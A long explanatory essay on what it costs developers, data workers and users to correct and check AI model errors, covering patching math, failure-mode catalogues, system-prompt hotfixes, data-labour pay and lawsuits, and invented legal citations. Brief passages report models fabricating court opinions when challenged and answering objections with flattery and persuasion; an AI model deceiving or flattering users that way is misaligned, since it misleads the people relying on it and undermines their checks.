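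The second example, a self-driving car, shows this better. A car that is safe on 99% of trips has little of the value of a fully self-driving one, because somebody still has to watch the road. For a car with 100 subsystems, the essay counts 100⁶, or a trillion, possible places for failures that involve six subsystems at once. There are only about 1.2 billion different sets of six, but that is still far too many to check one by one. If such failures make up 30% of the total, engineers could spend millions of hours on them and hardly lower the failure rate.

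One commenter replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely. Another argued that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate falls below some threshold, which fixing errors one at a time can sometimes achieve. Big technology companies, for instance, make a lot of money from software full of bugs. The writer answered that those bugs rarely kill anyone, and cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that put faulty software into use in 2012 and was ruined even though it fixed the problem in about 45 minutes.

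People use chatbots both to draft cover letters and to ask about doses of medicine. A developer may not need to correct every error in a model that drafts cover letters, but one rare error about a dose could cause serious harm.

### Repairing one error or a whole group

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, calculate how long it takes to work through a list of errors. They imagine a system that fails in M different situations. In each round, one situation comes up at random, and if the system still fails in it, the developer tries to repair that failure and succeeds with probability p. The expected number of rounds until nothing is left to repair is:

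(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

With 1,000 situations and a 50% chance of success, this is about 15,000 rounds. The first repair takes two rounds on average and the last takes 2,000, because by then 999 rounds in 1,000 bring up a situation the developer has already fixed. The first 500 repairs take about 1,400 rounds, and the last ten take about 5,900. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after collectors who keep getting duplicates when they need only one more coupon for a full set.

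Suppose the situations form K equal groups, each with a shared cause, and the developer tries to repair a whole group whenever one of its situations comes up. The formula is the same with K in place of M. With 100 groups of ten and a one-in-three chance that each attempt succeeds, the work takes about 1,600 rounds. With a 5% chance it takes about 10,400, still fewer than 15,000.

Chang and colleagues also calculate the backlog of failures that the developer has seen but not repaired. In this example, it peaks at about 250 with separate repairs and about 70 with group repairs at the one-in-three chance.

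The calculation assumes that every situation is equally common and that no repair undoes an earlier one. Its goal of leaving no failures at all is also stricter than most developers need. Separate repairs would halve the failure rate in the first 1,400 rounds. In practice the gains would probably come sooner, because common failures turn up first, but the rarest would take much longer.

Group repair also depends on finding real groups. Chang and colleagues propose listing the conditions a system must handle before any failure occurs. For example, a driverless car should stop for any public service vehicle parked in traffic. They say that a Tesla's fatal collision with a parked fire engine in 2023 led to a repair too narrow to prevent a similar crash with a school bus in 2025. Their evidence is weak, because they infer the narrow repair from a lack of further reports about fire engines, and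 the title of the article they cite for 2025 mentions "kid-sized dummies", which suggests a staged test.

Repairing errors one at a time may be enough if there are few of them, if they don't form meaningful groups, or if repairing a group is far harder than repairing a single error. With false facts, the number of groups depends on the goal of the repair. If the model has to give strangers' correct birthdays, each error is its own group, but if it only has to stop inventing birthdays, all the errors belong to one group.

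Developers can also use software to search for failures before users run into them. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes software that does this automatically, and reports high error rates for models on all five datasets the software started from. The software can find failures that users would rarely meet, although somebody still needs to know the correct answer.

### How quickly new kinds of failure turn up

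If errors fall into groups, the next question is how many groups there are. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, distinguish four things that people often confuse when they count errors. Suppose a model reviewing a contract gives the notice period as 60 days when the contract says 30:

- The failure event is this one wrong answer.
- The category is the label a researcher gives it, such as "factual error".
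- The failure mode is the recurring cause, perhaps a habit of reading the wrong clause. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they use categories as a rough substitute.
- The intervention is the repair, such as software that makes the model quote the clause it relied on. One intervention may deal with several categories.

Arbuzov and colleagues assume that within one field of use, the number of modes discovered grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures observed:

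q ≤ A + σ ln T

Here q is the number of modes discovered, T is the number of failures observed, A is a starting value, and σ (sigma) is the rate of discovery. The number of modes also can't exceed the total that exist in that field. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest number of failures that would allow q modes:

T ≥ e^((q − A)/σ)

Finding five more modes multiplies this minimum by e^(5/σ), whatever the value of A. With σ = 1.85, that is e^2.70, or about 15. Finding ten more multiplies it by e^5.41, or about 220. If developers found the first 17 modes in 10,000 failures, they would need at least about 150,000 failures to find 22 modes and 2.2 million to find 27. These minimums are good estimates of the actual number needed only if discovery stays close to the limit.

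The rate of 1.85 is a planning value rather than a measured law. It is the number of categories in the ErrorAtlas collection, 17, divided by the natural logarithm of 10,000, with A set to zero. Two other collections, of programming and mathematics errors, gave lower rates, down to 0.87. At a rate of 0.87, finding five more modes would take about 310 times as many failures.

Each of the three rates comes from a single count made at the end of its study. To test whether discovery is logarithmic, researchers would have to draw samples of different sizes from the same set of failures and count the modes in each. Arbuzov and colleagues knew of no published study that had done this for language models.

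The count of 17 also depends on how researchers sort errors. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 7,049 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. A language model described and labelled the first major error in each answer, then grouped the labels into categories. The default settings allowed at most 25 categories, and the instructions asked for broad ones, such as "Factual Error" instead of "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge". A different limit could easily have produced a different count. The final list also left out rare categories, which matter most for the effort needed to discover errors.

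Arbuzov and colleagues also consider a power law, in which the number of modes grows in proportion to T^b, with b between 0 and 1. The number of different words in a collection of text grows roughly like this, with b around 0.5. For error categories, a crude estimate from the same counts puts b at about 0.24 to 0.32. Starting from 17 modes, the two assumptions give very different costs:

| Additional modes | Logarithm, σ = 1.85 | Power law, b = 0.3 | Power law, b = 0.5 |
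|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 times as many failures | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 | 220 times | 4.7 times | 2.5 times |

New failure modes are easier to find under a power law because there are more of them. If developers observed 100 times as many failures, they would find eight or nine new modes under logarithmic growth, while a power law with b = 0.5 would take the total from 17 to 170. The logarithmic list is short but would take very long to complete, and the power-law list keeps growing. No one has the data to tell which is closer to the truth.

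### A short catalogue for a bounded use

The effort of finding rare failure modes matters less if a few common ones cause most failures. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that this often happens when a company uses a model for one narrow purpose, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction. The same kinds of documents, questions and mistakes recur, so the developer can list the main failure modes and fix the most frequent first.

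They approximate the share of failures that the m most frequent of C failure modes account for as ln m / ln C. With 17 modes, repairing the top five would fix about 57% of failures, and repairing the top ten would fix about 81%. They suggest planning for around 50 interventions in each field of use as a rule of thumb. They did not measure any of this in contract review, and they assume the number of modes there is limited.

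The strongest evidence cited for a few dominant kinds of error comes from a study of programming, in which two error messages accounted for 86% of the failures of 14 models on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. But the more common message, AssertionError, appears whenever a program's result fails a check, whatever the reason, so it may cover hundreds of unrelated mistakes. The other, NameError, means the program used a name it had not defined, often because a line loading standard code was missing. An automatic repair reduced NameErrors from 22.7% to 2.3%. A short list of categories is therefore useful only if one repair works for most of the errors in a category. For example, ErrorAtlas has a single category called "Factual Error", but no single repair could supply all the facts it covers.

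The standard is stricter for long documents. If a contract review involves 40 difficult decisions and the model has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of an error-free review is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that a company that needs whole documents to be correct may have to cover nearly every mode in the catalogue. The catalogue also becomes outdated if the company starts reviewing contracts from other jurisdictions or changes what it counts as a correct answer.

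In open-ended use, no finite set of interventions can cover every failure mode if new modes keep appearing that the existing interventions don't cover. The proof follows almost directly from this condition, and it doesn't rule out that the uncovered modes are so rare that together they hardly matter.

### Whether staff patch known blunders

In Mind Matters' *Verify, Then Trust*, the engineer Robert J. Marks claims that language models improve because programmers put "Band-Aids" on known blunders. He gives three main examples. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a picture with no elephants and got one with four, but in 2025 the same request produced none. Models also used to complete "John's mother had three children. Their names were Snap, Crackle and…?" with "Pop", after the cartoon characters on a cereal box, and now correctly answer "John". An earlier model also named bears that Russia had supposedly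 launched into space, but newer models say there were none. Marks suspects that there will never be enough of these fixes to cover every error.

His examples show that the answers changed, but he gives no evidence that anyone patched them. Better training in a new version could also have produced all three changes. One way to tell the difference is to ask a new question with the same trick, such as "Anna's father has four children. Their names are Spring, Summer, Autumn and…?" A stored correction about Snap and Crackle would not help the model answer this, but a general improvement in how it reads questions would.

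Marks also says that ChatGPT does mathematics with a "mixture of experts", which he describes as a gate that sends each question to the right software, but that describes tool use. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small network inside the model selects which to use for each token. The experts are parts of one language model and learn their roles during training. Tool use, such as passing a multiplication to a calculator, isn't much like a Band-Aid, because one calculator can handle any multiplication.

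Developers do write targeted patches, and Anthropic publishes some of them in its system prompts. In the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic corrects a single outdated fact by instructing the model not to send people with eating disorders to a helpline run by the organisation NEDA, because the line has been permanently disconnected.

Other prompt lines cover a whole kind of error. Anthropic's late 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5 instructed the model to write out the stated constraints of any familiar puzzle, because it could overlook small changes to the puzzle and get the answer wrong. The prompt also instructed the model to warn users about possible hallucinations when they asked for information unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet. That one instruction applied to a vast number of obscure facts, but it only added a warning to the answers without correcting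 them.

O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* calls prompt lines that correct specific errors "hotfixes", a programmer's term for quick repairs to software already in use. One makes Claude number each letter before giving the count. According to *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025), Anthropic removed all the hotfixes found in Claude 3.7's prompt when it released Claude 4, yet the new model still counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. The article infers that Anthropic had dealt with these problems in post-training. This is plausible, but "strawberry" is such a famous example that a model could get it right without having become better at counting.

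Anthropic keeps adding lines to Claude's system prompt as it removes old ones. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares a prompt to a warning sign, which usually means that somebody once did what it forbids. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found new instructions for Claude Fable 5.1 against reproducing lyrics and overusing words such as "genuinely". These instructions concern copyright and style rather than false facts, but they follow the same method of correcting one error at a time.

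In 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, repeated a suggestion to stick cheese to pizza with glue. Google says in its document *AI Overviews* that it makes changes that help with broad sets of searches, including ones it has never seen, rather than simply fixing searches "one by one". It also says that it removes individual responses that break its policies.

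The best evidence of general improvement is still Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, because fixing well-known errors one by one would hardly affect the results of a largely private test.

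## What correction costs developers and data workers

Correcting errors one at a time is expensive mainly because it takes so much skilled human work. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for appealing against a court decision. The developer has to go through five steps to correct it:

1. Find the error. A lawyer reads the chatbot's answers until a wrong one turns up, unless a user reports it first.
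2. Establish the truth. The lawyer looks up the deadline and checks for recent changes in the law.
3. Write and review a training example. One person writes the question and the right answer, preferably in several wordings, and another checks them.
4. Retrain the model on the example.
5. Check that nothing else broke, by giving the new version questions with known answers.

Developers can spread the cost of retraining and checking over many corrections. If one round of both cost $50,000, each correction in a batch of 1,000 would cost $50, while a single correction made alone would cost the full $50,000. The test questions also need checking. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair tasks, and found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the training-data industry. When a test is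 faulty, someone has to work out whether the model or the test caused a failure.

Batching does much less for the first three steps, because each wrong fact needs its own evidence.

### An illustrative cost per correction

The following figures are illustrative and do not estimate what any developer pays. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to train models and $170 for people in another speciality. The $20 rate for a general worker is an assumption.

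Developers often hire these people through a supplier, which adds its own charge. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train and test models, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The figure comes from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays The Information's report on one of Mercor's financial documents. At that ratio, a developer pays $1.50 for every dollar a contractor earns.

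Assume that checking one answer takes five minutes, establishing the truth takes 30, and writing and reviewing the example takes another 30. If a share e of the model's answers are wrong, the reader has to check 1/e answers on average to find one error. With hourly pay w, the cost of the first three steps is:

cost = 1.5 × w × (1 + 1/(12e))

The 1 is the hour spent on the truth and the example, and 1/(12e) is the number of hours spent looking for the error.

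| Who does the work | Hourly pay | A user has reported the error | One answer in 8 is wrong | One answer in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General worker | $20 (assumed) | $30 | $50 | $280 |
| Specialist | $170 | $255 | $425 | $2,380 |
| Attorney | $400 | $600 | $1,000 | $5,600 |

An attorney costs 20 times as much as a general worker at every error rate, but a general worker might not notice that an appeal deadline is wrong. The cost of correcting each error also rises as the model improves, because the attorney has to read more correct answers to find a wrong one. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about one wrong answer in eight on the hard questions in AA-Omniscience, and at that rate finding the error accounts for 40% of the cost. At one in 100, it accounts for almost 90%, because the attorney spends more than eight hours reading correct answers. The developer avoids most of this expense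 when users report errors, but by then someone has already received the false answer.

The times are guesses, and advertised rates may be higher than what most contractors earn. Still, single items of training data sell for comparable amounts. 虎嗅网 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of someone using an app, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete record of a work task. These records are used to teach a model how to do things rather than to correct its facts, but like corrections, they depend on human activity that is hard to produce in bulk.

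Unsorted text is far cheaper. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes how Google paid $10 million for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages. That is less than two cents a message. But an attorney's correction includes a judgment about what is true, which nobody has made for these messages.

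### How much developers spend on human data

Developers seldom disclose their spending on human data, so suppliers' revenue is the best guide. Mercor, one such supplier, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that, or around $560 million, came from developers of large AI models. Contractors received roughly $410 million of the $614 million.

Mercor was still growing fast in the summer. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Mercor said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) reports that the company raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. Its valuation had been $10 billion in October 2025.

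Surge AI, a competitor, had annual revenue above $1 billion and was profitable by mid-2025, according to a Reuters report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025). Its founder had built it without outside investors. The better-known Scale AI was worth more than $29 billion when Meta invested in it in 2025. UniPat, a Chinese company less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September 2026 to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion.

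Only part of this money pays for factual correction, and the share is unknown. Suppliers also sell programming exercises, evaluations of finished models and simulated workplaces where models can practise. For scale, Mercor's whole income for the half-year would buy about 600,000 of the attorney corrections in the illustration at $1,000 each, or about 110,000 at $5,600. A developer could afford to correct the errors that matter most, but not every error a model might make about obscure facts.

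Developers have also become more careful about buying data. 虎嗅网 describes them calculating the return on each purchase and running ablations, which means training a model with and without a dataset to measure its effect. A developer that buys 10,000 corrections may therefore pay again to find out whether they helped. Some developers have blacklisted suppliers whose data was messy.

The suppliers depend heavily on a few customers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 that also led to a class action against Mercor. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scale AI cut dozens of jobs in December from the team that refines models for the largest developers. Scale AI said it was still investing in that business.

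### Low pay and insecure work

Most data workers earn far less than $400 an hour. TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyan employees of the outsourcing firm Sama took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. An attorney on the advertised rate would earn at least 200 times as much. *In Kenya’s slums, they’re doing our digital dirty work* (Cockerell, 2025) and *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) both describe the Kenyans who train AI systems as underpaid, so the low pay did not end with that contract.

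Sama, formerly Samasource, gave a more favourable account, saying that its workers' incomes had risen fourfold after four years. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) examines this claim. Even if it is true, someone whose income quadruples from a very low level can still be poor. Samasource also said it wanted workers to move on within two years, so some of the rise could have come from later jobs.

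Data workers outside Africa are also poorly paid. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks such as tagging images and answering surveys, once had more than 500,000 registered workers. Kauffman, who relied on it as a full-time job after a serious illness, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that the work was typically underpaid. Amazon and its supporters have argued that they never meant it to be a full-time job. Kauffman replies that people who needed to work from home had no meaningful choice. In August 2026, news broke that Amazon would close the marketplace on 30 September.

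A whole workforce can lose its income when one client leaves. In April 2026, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract, according to allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends*. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that by November Sama was liquidating and blamed lawsuits.

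### The harm from content moderation

The worst documented harms come mainly from content moderation, in which workers review posts on platforms such as Facebook and remove those that break the rules. An Ethiopian woman who had done this work in Nairobi described it in DW's *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*: "All you see is manslaughter, dismembered bodies or people being burnt alive". Correcting facts is a different job, and someone who checks appeal deadlines for a chatbot does not face anything comparable.

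Content moderation and data labelling are easy to confuse because the same companies often do both. ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* describes Sama as moderating Facebook and Instagram while also labelling data for AI. Labelling can be disturbing too. HapaKenya (2026) cites an investigation that found Sama's annotators had to watch footage from Meta's smart glasses, including bathroom visits, pornography and people's bank cards. Sama's work for OpenAI was also closer to moderation than to fact-checking, because its staff labelled text to train a filter for toxic content.

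Some factual work involves upsetting material. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published by Dawn, gives the case of a model learning to write autopsy reports, which requires people to first sort and annotate thousands of examples. A doctor correcting a model's mistakes about child abuse or suicide might also encounter upsetting material. There is much less evidence about how often this happens in factual work than in moderation.

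In March 2026, Nothias, a researcher at New York University, reviewed the lawsuits in Kenya, which concern moderators. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. The judge kept Meta in the case in February 2023, after Motaung's lawyers pointed out that it offered its products and earned advertising revenue in Kenya.

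In January 2023, Meta closed the moderation centre that Sama ran for it, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. Two months later, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They alleged that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama. A judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. The court also ordered psychological care for moderators. Mediation then failed, and in December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

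Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could go to trial. The ruling settled where the moderators can sue but did not decide whether their allegations are true. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are also seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings over trauma and exploitation.

Sama's liquidation makes it more urgent to settle who employed the moderators, because a company without assets may be unable to pay compensation. The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, objects that outsourcing leaves workers to pursue a contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work. It wants compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of the outsourcing industry, Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged*.

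Workers have also organised. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed Africa's first union of content moderators, according to BHRRC, which tracks companies' human rights records. Kenyan annotators have a separate group, the Data Labelers Association. In September 2026, the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations sent a formal notice to Teleperformance, a French call centre and digital services company. allAfrica's *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (2026) reports that the three groups accuse the company's Kenyan subsidiary of violating employees' fundamental rights.

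### What AI can take over

AI can already do part of the work at every step. With AI feedback, a language model replaces the human raters who compare two replies. The developer writes a rule, such as "prefer the reply that makes fewer unsupported claims", and the model uses it to choose between the replies. Anthropic described such a method in 2022, using a written list of principles it called a constitution. People still write the rules and check samples of the model's choices.

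Automatic checking could save the most money when errors are rare. A grading model with web access, like the one OpenAI used on GPT-5.2, can flag answers that look wrong. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong overall, but one in eight of the flagged answers is. Having an attorney read only the flagged answers would cut the cost of correcting an error from $5,600 to $1,000, not counting the cost of computing. The grading model would still miss some errors, especially if it had learned the same falsehoods as the model it was checking.

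Training examples written by a model, called synthetic data, can replace most of the human writing. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, which no developer would pay lawyers to write. But a model can write as many documents about a wrong deadline as about the right one, so a person or system still has to determine which deadline is correct.

If AI did everything else in the first three steps, the illustrative cost would fall to $300 for an attorney and $15 for a general worker. It would often fall further, because a model can look up a deadline in an official source without an attorney. The remaining expense would come from cases where the sources disagree, nobody has published the answer, or applying the rule takes professional judgment.

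The market in late 2026 suggests that automation has gone furthest in simple tasks. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* links the closure to AI changing the kind of work people did there, though Amazon could have had other reasons to close an ageing service. Spending on specialist work, by contrast, has risen. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor expected its annualised revenue to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026 and plans to open an office in Asia next year.

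Mercor expects people to account for a smaller share of its costs. Its gross margin, the part of revenue left after paying contractors and other direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 46% for next year and 56% for 2030. Direct costs would then fall from 67% of revenue to 44%, but total pay could still grow if revenue grew fast enough to offset the smaller share.

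Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. "Salaries" probably covers only Mercor's own staff, because contractors receive about two-thirds of its revenue. The statement therefore does not mean that AI does three quarters of the work.

Developers are also replacing human ratings with simulated software environments, where a program checks whether a model has completed a task. Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs these environments, in July 2026. One program can grade millions of attempts, but people usually have to design the task and decide what counts as success. 虎嗅网 reports that demand has shifted from labels to tasks, environments and the programs that check results. This helps explain why specialists are sought after while simple labelling declines.

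Developers still need records of real work, even with synthetic data. MIT Technology Review found that developers were buying the code and messages of failed startups because they had reached the limits of public and synthetic data. It also noted that no company had released tests comparing real records with the alternatives, so it is uncertain how much the real records add.

People are still most useful for correcting facts where a model has no reliable source to consult. For example, a lawyer may have to decide which of two conflicting rulings applies, or an engineer may have to measure something nobody has measured before. Their answers also need checking, because two people can make the same mistake, as the raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues did.

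## What checking answers and missing errors costs users

Developers correct only some of a model's errors, so the people who use its answers have to catch the rest. A user saves time by not working out the answer, but spends some of it on checking and sometimes misses an error. Using the model is worthwhile if:

S > V + p × M

S is the time saved in producing the answer, and V is the time spent checking it. p is the probability that an error remains after the check, and M is the loss from a missed error, measured in working time.

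Suppose a lawyer needs an earlier court decision to support a point in a brief. Finding and reading one by hand takes 30 minutes. A chatbot suggests one in a minute, and reading it carefully takes 25 more, so the lawyer saves 4 minutes. The loss from a missed error, M, can be set at $3,000, the median payment that the legal data company Vaquill found among US cases in which a lawyer had to pay for relying on AI-invented material. At $400 an hour, that equals 450 minutes of work. The lawyer breaks even when p, the chance that the citation is still wrong after the careful read, is 4/450, or about 0.9%. If one citation in 100 is still wrong, the chatbot saves no time on average.

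A quicker check leaves more errors. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sets out what catches each kind of mistake. A free lookup shows whether a case exists, but only a careful read shows whether it supports the point. The table compares the two checks, with assumed error rates:

| Check | Checking time | Still wrong afterwards | Expected cost of missed errors | Time gained or lost |
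|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up whether the case exists | 1 minute | 5% | 22.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes gained |
| Read the case carefully | 25 minutes | 1% | 4.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes lost |

The lookup leaves five times as many errors as the careful read but still has the lower total, because the $3,000 counts only what the lawyer pays. A client who loses a case over a bad citation may lose far more. If M is 100 hours, checking and missed errors together add up to 301 minutes per citation with the lookup and 85 with the careful read. But an error that no opponent or judge notices may cost the lawyer nothing, so the lawyer's own average cost is probably below $3,000.

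### What the $186 estimate counts

A widely repeated estimate puts the cost of poor AI-generated work at $186 per employee per month. It comes from BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, which presents an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers that the coaching company and Stanford's Social Media Lab ran in August and September 2025. "Workslop" is their word for AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. Of those surveyed, 40% said they had received some in the previous month, and each instance took about two hours on average to deal with. The researchers converted this time into money using the salaries respondents reported, according to Entrepreneur's *AI-Generated Workslop Is a $9 Million Productivity Problem, Say Stanford Researchers*.

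BetterUp also estimates that workslop costs a company with 10,000 employees $9 million a year. The $186 a month must be the cost per affected worker, because applying it to the 40% of employees who received workslop gives $8.9 million a year, while applying it to every employee gives about $22 million. The average across all employees is about $74 a month.

Even that overstates the cost of using AI, because a colleague's work would take time to deal with anyway. A BetterUp scientist told AB magazine that recipients would have spent only about 20 minutes less if the sender had not used AI. That is one sixth of the two hours, and one sixth of $186 is $31 per affected worker, or about $12 per employee.

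The estimate also covers much more than hallucinations, because workslop includes documents that are too long, hard to read or short of context, even if everything in them is true. The estimate leaves out the time the sender saved, so it can't show whether the company gained or lost overall. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 18% of respondents in the same survey who used AI at work admitted sending unhelpful or low-quality AI content. They may have saved time by leaving extra work to their colleagues.

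In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to Claude, Hetzscholdt uses the $186 to estimate the cost of the time people spend checking and redoing fabricated analyses. But the survey relied on what people remembered about workslop in general, and it didn't time anyone or measure fabricated analyses separately.

### Why people skip the check

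Some errors take nearly as long to find as the original task took. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a study at the Yale School of Medicine in which first-year students revised their own clinical notes using AI drafts. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, but the drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A doctor can find such omissions only by remembering the consultation or checking a record of it, which uses up some of the time the draft saved. The students could compare the draft with their own notes, but a doctor who relies on the software from the start would have no such notes.

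Legal errors vary in the same way. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. The cases in these briefs are real, so checking that they exist doesn't reveal these errors. Catching a needless concession takes a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute.

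Asking a model to check itself can make matters worse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Axios cites a Harvard study in which professionals from Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they objected, the more its replies used persuasive tactics such as flattery.

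According to Axios, a March 2026 paper found that service workers failed to validate AI-generated content mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* cites a survey of 150 marketers in which only 54% of organisations included fact-checking in their quality control for AI content. Expertise may not help much. Fortune (2026) reports that experts are no less likely to be fooled in their own fields, and a recent book about AI and truth contained several invented or misattributed quotations.

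As models improve, users find fewer errors per hour of checking and may stop checking. By the formula, this is reasonable when the expected loss from missed errors is smaller than the time spent checking. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and a check takes five minutes and catches every error. If a missed error loses the user an hour, the expected loss without the check is only 0.6 minutes, so skipping it makes sense. If a missed error loses 100 hours, the expected loss is an hour, and the check is still well worth five minutes.

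### Invented citations in court

Courts provide an unusually good record of missed errors because judges often explain them in public. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, HEC Paris researcher Damien Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, usually fake citations. He also includes some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. He had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

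News reports sometimes misstate these counts. Voss reports 1,598 US cases by June 2026, but that was almost certainly the worldwide total. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 cases worldwide on 4 June, and freeCodeCamp put its total at 1,633 later that month. The US count was still only 1,395 in mid-September.

By 10 October the worldwide total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States. Vaquill counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Many ended in a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases and a payment in 158.

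The number of cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and says he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

But some of the decline could be due to a delay in adding cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, assuming cases are grouped by the date of the decision. freeCodeCamp puts the total in January at around 700, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of the older cases since then. He will probably add more to the recent quarters as well.

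The kind of error may also be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit said the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Opponents and judges need longer to catch these than to find that a case doesn't exist, so more of them may be missing from the database. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed errors or how many lawyers used AI without any error.

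### The penalty in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*

The largest payment Vaquill found in a US lawyer's case was $110,204, in Joanne Couvrette's $12 million lawsuit against her two brothers for control of the family winery in Oregon. Her lawyers filed three briefs over five months that contained 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

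After the brothers' lawyers noticed the false material, Couvrette's lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, removed it and refiled the argument, but the new version still misstated the law. The judge called the refiling an attempted cover-up and found no evidence that Brigandi had verified the new version. He also thought Couvrette might have helped produce the fakes. In December 2025 the judge dismissed her claims permanently, as NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) recounts, and fined Brigandi $15,500.

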